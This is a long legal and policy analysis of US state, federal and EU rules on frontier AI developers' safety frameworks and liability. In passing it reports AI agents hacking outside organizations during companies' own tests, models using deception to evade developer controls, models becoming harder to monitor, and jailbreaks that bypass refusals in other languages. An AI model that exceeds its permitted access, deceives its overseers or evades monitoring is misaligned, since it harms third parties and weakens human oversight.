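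The Illinois auditor will check whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's framework and transparency requirements. The audit should expose a developer that promises a test and skips it. But if a developer promises little in its framework, the auditor can truthfully report full compliance. SB 1047 would also have required reasonable care, so an auditor would have had to consider whether the developer had taken it.

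The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can forbid it to copy or remove documents. State officials are entitled only to a redacted version of the audit report, whereas SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the full version. Still, an outside auditor will see the unredacted framework and can compare it with what the staff do, a check that neither California nor New York requires.

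### Why a company might promise less

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test whether its models can help with biological weapons, and the test would delay a new model by two weeks and cost $5 million in sales (both figures are invented). Under California's SB 53, the developer can run the test and lose the sales, or skip it and risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It can also remove the test from its framework and publish a justification within 30 days of the change, but the law does not require the justification to be a good one.

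A higher penalty would deter the company from breaking its promise but not from rewriting the framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that he thought SB 53's "floor" was low: a company has to adopt a voluntary plan of its choice, change it when necessary, and not violate it or lie about it.

Under SB 1047, rewriting the framework would have been risky. If one company broke a demanding protocol once and another followed a thin protocol perfectly, a court could have considered the quality of both protocols and decided that the second company was the careless one. The newer laws penalize only the company that broke its protocol.

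Publishing a framework puts some pressure on a company to keep its commitments. Customers, journalists and the company's own staff can compare the old framework with the new one, and a company that has advertised its caution may be embarrassed to abandon it. The frameworks' recent history suggests that this pressure has some effect but that competition often outweighs it.

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. It stopped treating persuasion as a category of severe risk and added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 similarly said that it might not adopt some measures unless other companies did too. OpenAI had dropped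 persuasion, but in September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tests for.

Anthropic's framework already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In May 2025, eight days before releasing its first model under a stricter security standard, the company narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered theft of the model weights by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it withdrew its central promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready. The revised framework separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

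SB 53 cannot have caused the changes of spring 2025, because Newsom had not yet signed it. Anthropic's largest retreat came less than two months after the law took effect, which fits the theory that companies promise less when their promises are legally binding. But Anthropic's stated reason was that pausing alone while competitors continued would not make the world safer. These revisions are stronger evidence that competition weakens companies' promises than that the statutes weaken them. They also show that requiring a company to follow its current framework does little to stop the company from weakening it.

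A developer that relaxed its safeguards under a competitor clause would still comply with SB 53, since it would be following its framework. In a negligence case the clause would protect it much less, because a company cannot excuse carelessness by announcing in advance that it will copy its rivals. The reasoning behind the clause might still help, because a safeguard prevents less harm if criminals can get the same assistance elsewhere. The developer would have to prove that the competitor's model was an equally good substitute.

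### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune, OpenAI's framework required such models to have safeguards against behavior like deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

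OpenAI replied that it was complying with the law and that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In a safety report published with the model, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to operate alone for long periods. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

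SB 53 excuses a false statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI would therefore have to persuade a court that its reading of its framework was correct, not just honest. The statute doesn't specify whether unclear frameworks should be read in the developer's favor. If they are, developers could protect themselves by drafting vaguely. SB 1047 would have addressed this problem by requiring protocols to state their requirements objectively.

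The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action on the complaint had become public by early December 2026, so its merits remain undecided.

The state has since sued OpenAI over other events. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports that autonomous OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. The attorney general opened an investigation in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He filed a lawsuit in mid-November. He accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls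 OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) says the alleged deception concerned the company's safety claims.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, so this is not a case of downstream misuse, but it shows how a safety promise can create legal risk beyond SB 53. States can sue over deceptive claims under older consumer-protection laws, as Florida has also done, and SB 53's $1 million cap does not apply to those laws. A company can reduce this risk by promising less, but then it can offer customers and investors less reassurance.

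The hack also suggests that SB 53's reporting duty is narrow. Most of its categories of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. An incident that hurt nobody would count only if the model had used deception to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

### Can a victim use a broken framework in court?

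Private individuals cannot collect the penalties in these laws. New York's RAISE Act does not create a private right to sue over violations, and neither does Illinois's act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Using a violation as evidence in a negligence case is a separate matter, and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act state that they do not limit rights and remedies under existing law.

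California courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it violated a statute and the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done. New York courts generally treat the violation of a state safety statute as negligence in itself, while Illinois courts treat it as strong but rebuttable evidence of negligence.

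Suppose a developer skips a biological test that its framework promised, and a terrorist then uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 200 people. The victims' families could argue that SB 53 exists to prevent this kind of harm. The developer would answer that SB 53 is a disclosure law and sets no standard of care. The families could reply that the law also requires a developer to "comply with" its framework. No court has decided the question. Even if the families won that argument, they would have to prove that the test would have led the company to stop the attack. In California, the resulting presumption of negligence would also not by itself establish that the developer owed them a duty.

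The presumption is unlikely to help the hospital or the families in Tumbler Ridge, because these laws were written to prevent catastrophes, not a single fraud or school shooting. These plaintiffs could still use a developer's broken promise as ordinary evidence of carelessness if the promise covered the safeguard that failed. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a jury could consider an employer's own safety rules when deciding what reasonable care required. Such rules are not conclusive, since a cautious company may promise more than the law demands.

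Under the laws states have enacted, following a safety framework does not protect a developer from a negligence suit. A victim can concede that the developer kept every commitment in its framework and still argue that a reasonable company would have committed to more. Some legislators have proposed to change this. Illinois SB 3444, for example, would shield developers that publish safety documents unless they caused a catastrophe intentionally or recklessly.

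## Illinois SB 3444 and other offers of protection in return for compliance

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February 2026. The bill offered developers of the largest models immunity from liability for certain catastrophes if they published two safety documents and had not caused the catastrophe intentionally or recklessly. Other legislators have proposed similar exchanges with more requirements or less protection for developers.

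### What SB 3444 asked for

The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than $100 million of computing, to train. It defined a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that such a model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model itself doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill would therefore not have given a developer immunity if a gang shut down a power grid by directing the developer's model at every step.

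Victims of smaller disasters could have sued as before, so the protection began only where the damage was worst.

The first document was a safety protocol containing a "high-level summary" of how the developer tested for critical harms, what thresholds it used, how it reduced the risks and whether it used outside assessors. The developer also had to give examples of what it "may" do if a model reached each threshold. The second was a transparency report summarizing the test results. Developers could redact trade secrets and other proprietary information from both. The bill did not provide for anyone to check whether the tests were adequate or the safeguards worked.

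The developer also had to follow its protocol, but only "prior to the release" of the model. The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor its own service for critical harm, so a developer could apparently have promised to monitor, failed to do so after release, and kept its immunity.

SB 3444 also offered easier routes to immunity. A developer did not need new documents for a model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a broadly similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's code of practice, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, regardless of the results. Compliance with another state's similar framework also counted, so a company that followed California's SB 53, which gives no immunity in that state, might have gained immunity in Illinois.

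SB 315, which Illinois enacted instead, also lets developers comply through a federal standard. But that standard must require outside audits at least as rigorous as the state's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### A hundred deaths

Suppose a developer's protocol promises a test of whether its model will help people make chemical weapons. The developer runs the test in English, the model refuses every request, and the developer publishes a summary. Its competitors test in several languages, because researchers have shown that a model may refuse a request in English but answer it in another language. Nobody at this developer thinks to do so. A year later, a group gets the model to explain in another language how to make a nerve agent, and uses the agent to kill 100 people.

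The developer was careless, since a competent team would have known about the problem. It was probably not reckless, because nobody at the company had noticed the risk. Under SB 3444 the developer would therefore be immune, and the families could sue only the killers, who are unlikely to have much money.

Under ordinary negligence law, the families would have a good argument on breach. If each death counts as a $10 million loss, the total is $1 billion. Suppose testing in other languages and fixing the problems found would have cost $2 million. The Hand formula would require both if together they reduced the chance of such an attack by more than 0.2 percentage points. The competitors' practice would be further evidence that the tests were feasible. The families would still have to prove that the developer owed them a duty and that the group would probably have failed without the model's help.

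If the families had a 40% chance of winning $1 billion, the immunity would be worth $400 million to the developer. The documents would have cost it almost nothing, because it had already run the test.

The threshold of 100 would also have produced strange lawsuits. If an attack had killed 99 people and seriously injured nobody, the families could have sued for negligence. In a case near the threshold, the developer would have had to argue that its model had helped to kill or seriously injure more people than the victims' lawyers claimed.

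The exception for recklessness would have given companies a reason not to look for problems. If an engineer had warned that the model answered in other languages, and a manager had released it anyway, the families could have called that reckless. A company that never checked would have been safer from that claim, whereas in an ordinary negligence case, failing to check can itself be careless.

### OpenAI's change of mind

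According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Cunningham described SB 3444 as "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI testified for the bill and said its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", as Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*.

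Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on stricter liability bills, told Munis that developers would get "near total protection" from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement. Another law professor, Anat Lior, said that fault typically does not matter when a company engages in highly dangerous activities, so a test of intent or recklessness set the bar "very low". She was comparing the test with strict liability, which no court has yet applied to AI development. But the bar was also well below ordinary negligence, the standard that applies to almost everyone.

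In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". It said it had backed the bill because it would help harmonize safety rules, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the safe harbor for an endorsement. This explanation is hard to accept because SB 3444 required developers to publish information only as a condition of immunity, so without the safe harbor the bill would have done almost nothing.

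By then OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. The Illinois Senate extended the committee deadline for SB 3444 three times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22 without a committee vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Unless legislators revive the bill, it will expire when the General Assembly ends in January 2027.

### Texas, Colorado and other designs

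Texas has a defense in force, but it protects developers from very little. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, prohibits a short list of practices, such as developing or deploying an AI system with the aim of encouraging people to harm themselves, hurt others or commit crimes. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and he must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. The maximum fine is $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot fix.

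One provision protects a defendant if another person used its system in a prohibited way, even if the defendant took no precautions. Another protects a company that discovers its own violation through user feedback, adversarial testing, or an internal review. Only a company that relies on an internal review must also substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognized framework.

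Both provisions apply only when the attorney general sues under the act. The hospital that lost $20 million to a fraudster could still sue for negligence in Texas. The act gives the hospital no claim of its own, and the attorney general would struggle to show that the developer of a general writing tool intended to encourage fraud.

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act) would have given AI developers immunity, but only for errors their product made while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a model card describing the product's training data, test results, limitations and safeguards, along with the instructions that shape its behavior, including hidden ones. The developer would also have had to tell professionals about known ways the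 product fails.

These conditions were stricter than those in SB 3444. The model card had to be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's industry peers. A developer could withhold parts of its instructions only if they were trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it had to justify each redaction in writing. It had 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. If it missed the deadline, it lost immunity for later harm that the delay caused.

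Disclosure makes more sense as a condition of immunity for professional use than for misuse. A doctor who reads that a product often gets children's doses wrong can check the dose, and a patient injured by her carelessness can still sue her. A fraudster has no interest in avoiding the harm. The immunity in Lummis's bill would not have covered fraud anyway, because it applied only to professional services. The bill was meant to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress had not passed it by then.

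Colorado's 2024 AI Act required more of developers and offered them weaker protection. A developer that met the act's detailed requirements would have gained a presumption that it had taken reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It would have had to give deployers information about the system's known risks, training data and testing, publish a summary of how it managed the risk of discrimination, and report any discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it. The attorney general, who alone could enforce the act, could still have rebutted the presumption with evidence of carelessness.

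The state repealed the act before it took effect, so no court ever applied the presumption. The repeal followed federal litigation over the act, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, did not become law. It would have had the attorney general license independent private organizations to set safety standards, test AI models and certify those that met them. In an early version, certification would have helped protect a developer in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The attorney general could have withdrawn a license if, for example, the certifier lost its independence from the industry or its methods became obsolete.

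| Design | What the developer must do | What it gets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, use by others | Nothing | Protection from fines under the Texas act | In force |
| SB 3444 | Publish its own protocol and test summary, follow the protocol until release, avoid recklessness | Immunity for certain catastrophes | Stalled in committee |
| Texas, self-discovered violations | Find the violation through feedback, testing or a review that follows a recognized framework | Protection from fines under the Texas act | In force |
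| RISE Act | Publish detailed documents, keep them current, avoid recklessness | Immunity for errors in professional use | Not passed |
| Colorado | Inform deployers and the public, report discrimination | A presumption of reasonable care that the state can rebut | Repealed before taking effect |
| SB 813 | Satisfy a licensed certifier | Some protection in injury lawsuits | Not passed |

A sensible legislature would give the strongest protection to developers that meet the hardest conditions, but these proposals do not. SB 3444 offered developers full immunity for the worst harms in exchange for documents they could write to suit themselves, while Colorado required more specific duties in exchange for a presumption that the state could overcome.

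Lawmakers have continued to pursue private certification after SB 813. Transformer reports that by mid-May 2026, Connecticut's legislature had passed a bill for a voluntary pilot program in which independent organizations would assess AI systems. Members of Congress have also taken up the idea of private certification.

### The contest in Washington

On March 20, 2026, the Trump administration published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of recommendations to Congress. One was that states should not be allowed to penalize developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Unlike SB 3444, the framework included no requirement that developers publish or test anything in return.

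If Congress adopted a broad version of this rule, the hospital would lose its state-law claim because the fraudster broke the law, and the families in the Florida State University cases could lose theirs for the same reason. But the framework also said that states should keep their power to enforce laws that apply to everyone, including laws against fraud, and negligence law is among the most general. Congress would have to decide whether to treat a negligence claim over someone else's crime as an ordinary lawsuit that could continue or as a penalty that states could not impose.

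Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, also from March, took the opposite approach. It would require developers to mitigate reasonably foreseeable harms and would let individuals sue, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. Developers of advanced models could be fined at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in federal evaluations, as Barnes & Thornburg explain in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

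In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the bill would require frontier developers to disclose information about their models and undergo a form of third-party audit. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that the maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, whereas the state laws cap penalties at $1 million to $3 million.

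The draft would also override state rules on AI model development for three years. But it would expressly preserve the common law and laws of general application, according to The Hill's *House lawmakers introduce draft for national AI framework* (2026). A victim's negligence claim would therefore be much more likely to survive than under a broad version of the White House recommendation. The House Democratic Commission on AI still opposed the draft within hours, saying in a statement reproduced by Legis1 that it did not "meet the enormity of the moment".

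Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the parts on frontier models and introduced them in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risks from frontier AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It would also let a federal Secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and violating the order could cost up to $10 million per day. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft because it preempted too much state law, endorsed the narrower bill, according to Capitol Releases. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on July 23.

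In September, the Senate negotiators who wanted a federal duty of care were considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). If the government blocked a model, the company could challenge the decision in federal court, Stan reports.

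Like the duty in SB 1047, this duty could apply before anyone was hurt, but victims might not be able to sue a developer that breached it. If the planned preemption of state AI laws included negligence claims, the new duty would replace victims' right to bring those claims instead of adding to it. The senators had not published a text by mid-September, so outsiders could not tell whether they intended to preempt negligence claims.

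Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said the committee could consider a bill only in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks on the same day in October that Trahan released her draft to make it easier to sue developers.

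None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any that have not passed will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Until Congress acts, state law will continue to govern most claims against developers over other people's misuse.

### Who gains from the bargain

The best argument for conditional protection is that developers would know what to do before they release a model. In the railway station case, a jury might decide years later that reasonable care required tests in other languages. A certifier could add those tests to its standard within weeks of a researcher publishing the weakness, and developers would have to run them to keep their certificates, which might save more lives than a lawsuit. Texas's act stays current more simply, by referring to the latest version of NIST's framework, so it changes without a new vote.

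Predictability matters most to small companies, which often cannot afford to fight even a weak claim. A certificate that ended such cases early could keep these companies in business. Since 2018, Ohio has made a similar offer to companies facing data-breach lawsuits.

SB 3444 would not have helped small companies much because it covered only models that were extremely expensive to train. Certification could even put them at a disadvantage. A $500,000 assessment would be a minor expense for OpenAI but a sixth of the annual revenue of a company that takes in $3 million.

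The best argument against protection, made by van der Merwe and colleagues, is that developers will take no more care than the condition requires. Suppose a developer has installed every safeguard that its certifier requires, and an additional filter would cost $200,000 a year and prevent another $1 million in expected harm. Under the Hand formula, the developer would be negligent to leave it out. If certification brings full immunity, the developer has no legal reason to install the filter, but under a rebuttable presumption a victim can still show a jury the figures and win.

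A certifier could demand more of developers by requiring the filter, but it might be reluctant to upset the companies that pay it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later failed, and the banks selling those investments had paid for the ratings. Certifiers that compete for AI developers' business would have a similar reason to be lenient. The threat of losing a state license would deter leniency only if the attorney general had enough staff and expertise to notice it.

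The FRONTIER Act could make this problem worse. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), it would give licensed verifiers broad immunity for harms connected with the systems they assess, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. It would also exempt their reports from freedom-of-information requests. A verifier may need some protection, because a single catastrophe could cost far more than all the fees it has ever earned. But if victims cannot sue a careless verifier and the public cannot read its reports, almost no one except the government can check its work.

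Immunity also leaves someone else to pay for the harm. When Congress limited lawsuits against vaccine makers in 1986, it created a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines, paid for by a tax on each dose. Those people do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Federal regulators also have to approve a vaccine before the company can sell it. SB 3444 would have created no such fund and required no official approval. The families of the people killed at the railway station would have received nothing from the developer, even if they could prove that a $2 million test would have prevented the attack.

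## The EU's code of practice and US guidelines on misuse

The laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further and requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks, whether or not they have promised to. A 2025 code of practice explains how they can do so. The nearest American equivalent is NIST's voluntary draft guideline on misuse.

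### The duties in the AI Act

The Act calls a developer a "provider" and puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Article 55 of the Act requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

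These duties have applied since August 2025, including to open-weight models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who retrains another company's model generally becomes a provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so the duties stay with the original developer.

Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The Commission appointed independent experts to fill in the details. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers misuse and names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

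That list does not include supplier fraud or sexual deepfakes. Sexual deepfakes are among the examples that a developer must consider when looking for other systemic risks, but it could conclude that they do not qualify because much older models can make them. xAI signed this chapter months before Grok began generating images on X that undressed real people.

### One misuse risk, step by step

Unlike SB 53, the EU code would cover an attack in which a gang shuts down a power grid by directing a model at every step, because the code applies to models that make such attacks much easier for people to carry out.

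A developer preparing to release a model that is very good at programming must first write risk scenarios, such as one in which five criminals with little training use the model to break into a grid operator's control system.

The developer then decides how much risk is acceptable. It must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and justify them in its safety framework. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives the framework unredacted. The code also requires a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and safeguards can fail. In an invented example, a developer decides that the risk becomes unacceptable when amateurs using the model can complete 30% of simulated break-ins. With a margin of five percentage points, it has to act at 25%.

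The developer then tests the model. The code requires testers to match the abilities of likely attackers, for example by giving the model suitable tools and enough computing power, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts, according to the institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). If amateurs complete 26% of the break-ins using a version without safeguards, the result is over the working limit of 25%, and the developer cannot release the model as it stands.

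The developer adds filters and account monitoring, then tests again. The safeguards must resist jailbreaks and retraining well enough for the way the developer plans to release the model. If amateurs now complete only 12% of the break-ins, even when they try to get round the safeguards, the developer can go ahead. But if it planned to publish the weights, the gang could run the model without the filters or monitoring, and the relevant figure would still be 26%.

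A developer should normally give the AI Office a report on a model by the day of its release. The report must explain why the developer considers the risk acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. It must include all relevant test results, the limitations of the safeguards, and any available reports from outside evaluators. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder for developers to show only flattering examples. The developer has to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

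The developer's work continues after release. If someone publishes a jailbreak that raises the amateurs' success rate to 27%, the developer must reassess the risk and update its report. If an attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts a power grid, the developer must report it within two days of learning that its model was involved. It must later explain which inputs the attackers used and how they got past the safeguards.

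The deadline for reporting is ten days if the model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a death. A developer might therefore have to report a school shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge, even though the code does not list such shootings among its four risks. The code would not have required the developer to call the police before the shooting.

The code's ban on releasing a model at unacceptable risk resembles the one that New York's legislature passed and then removed. Its main weakness is that the developer chooses the 30%, so another company might choose 60% and release the same model without adding safeguards. A template from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a far more permissive example. It treats a model as unacceptable if it can autonomously carry out attacks with the "sophistication and scale typically associated with nation-state cyber operations", at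 no more than the cost of human experts. A model that only helped amateurs break into a power company could fall below that level. METR notes that the code does not prescribe this wording. The AI Office can also challenge a developer's justification, a power that SB 53 does not give California.

### How "state of the art" raises the standard

The code requires developers' frameworks and model evaluations to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available at the time. METR (2025) therefore reads the code as requiring developers to exceed best practice in their frameworks.

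This can be stricter than negligence law as Choi describes it, because the code often calls for developers to adopt research before it becomes established practice, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. In the nerve-agent example, a convincing published study could be enough to require a developer to test in other languages before any competitor did.

The required level of care can therefore rise without anyone amending the code. Developers must assess their frameworks at least once a year and keep them state of the art. They must also update a model's report if better testing methods cast serious doubt on its conclusions. New research can also raise the standard for safeguards. After O'Brien and colleagues' results on filtering biological data, a developer planning to publish weights had a harder time justifying training on unfiltered data.

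A company can also dispute whether a new paper represents the forefront or just an unproven idea, and the best available tests may still be poor. The code's list of specified risks also does not update automatically. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

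### What signing buys

Signing the code gives a developer a recognized way to show that it complies with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, says that signatories that adhere to the code will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) predicts that signatories will face fewer audits and simpler information requests. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

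But the code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could accept that a developer had carried out every step and still find that the developer had not adequately reduced a risk.

Following a harmonised standard gives a developer stronger protection than following the code. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. A developer that meets one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers, so the regulator would have to show otherwise. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe signing the code as bringing a "presumption of conformity", but Article 55 gives that presumption only to harmonised standards and lets developers rely on the code until one is available.

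The chapter contains one narrow presumption of its own, that a company satisfies the measure on allocating responsibility for risk if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. That separation might help in disputes where managers overrule investigators, as allegedly happened at OpenAI before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. But a company can separate the roles on its organization chart without giving the risk executive any real power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says this measure needs more clarification than the others on managing responsibility.

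Neither the code nor a harmonised standard protects a developer from a victim's lawsuit. National courts apply their own negligence law and, for newer products, the revised Product Liability Directive. Under the Directive, breaking mandatory safety rules can lead a court to presume a defect. Compliance is only evidence of care, as it is in American courts, but breaking the Act could count against the developer. In Germany, for example, a company can be liable for breaching a statute meant to protect people like the victim, though it is unsettled whether Article 55 is such a statute.

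### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the other signatories do not make models advanced enough for the safety chapter to be relevant. xAI signed only that chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Brundage and colleagues note that Chinese developers have not signed either. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 if it offers an advanced model in the EU. It must show the AI Office that it has met its duties in another adequate way, which could mean more paperwork than signing.

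### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers over developers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule on August 2, 2026. The EU had postponed many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, but not its rules for general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office can demand documents, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce risks, or have a model withdrawn. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

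The European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. But the AI Office used its formal powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first requests on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk.

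The EU AI Office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked outside organizations during the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

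By early December the office had not announced a formal case or a fine under these rules. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the office might open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

These incidents happened in the companies' own tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the Act's powers reach in such cases. A company might argue that the Act regulates models on the EU market and not internal tests, but that argument would not help a developer whose customer used a released model to attack a power grid. The cases could still show how much evidence the office expects in support of a claim that a risk is acceptable.

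The office also needs enough staff to check what developers tell it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter described by Uuk, Pour Demain and others warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify test results. In the grid example, a regulator could read in the developer's report that amateurs had completed 12% of the break-ins, but it would have to repeat some of the tests to check that figure.

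### How well companies meet the code

No published study appears to score signatories against the final code. The closest is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria similar to some of the code's provisions. It scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, gave more weight to those the researchers considered important, and gave companies less credit for saying they "may" do something than for saying they "will". Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

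These scores measure published promises, and a company might do more or less than it has promised. The AI Office also sees documents that the researchers did not. The researchers used their own criteria, so a score of 35% does not mean that a company met 35% of the code. Still, the 52% figure suggests that companies could improve considerably by copying each other.

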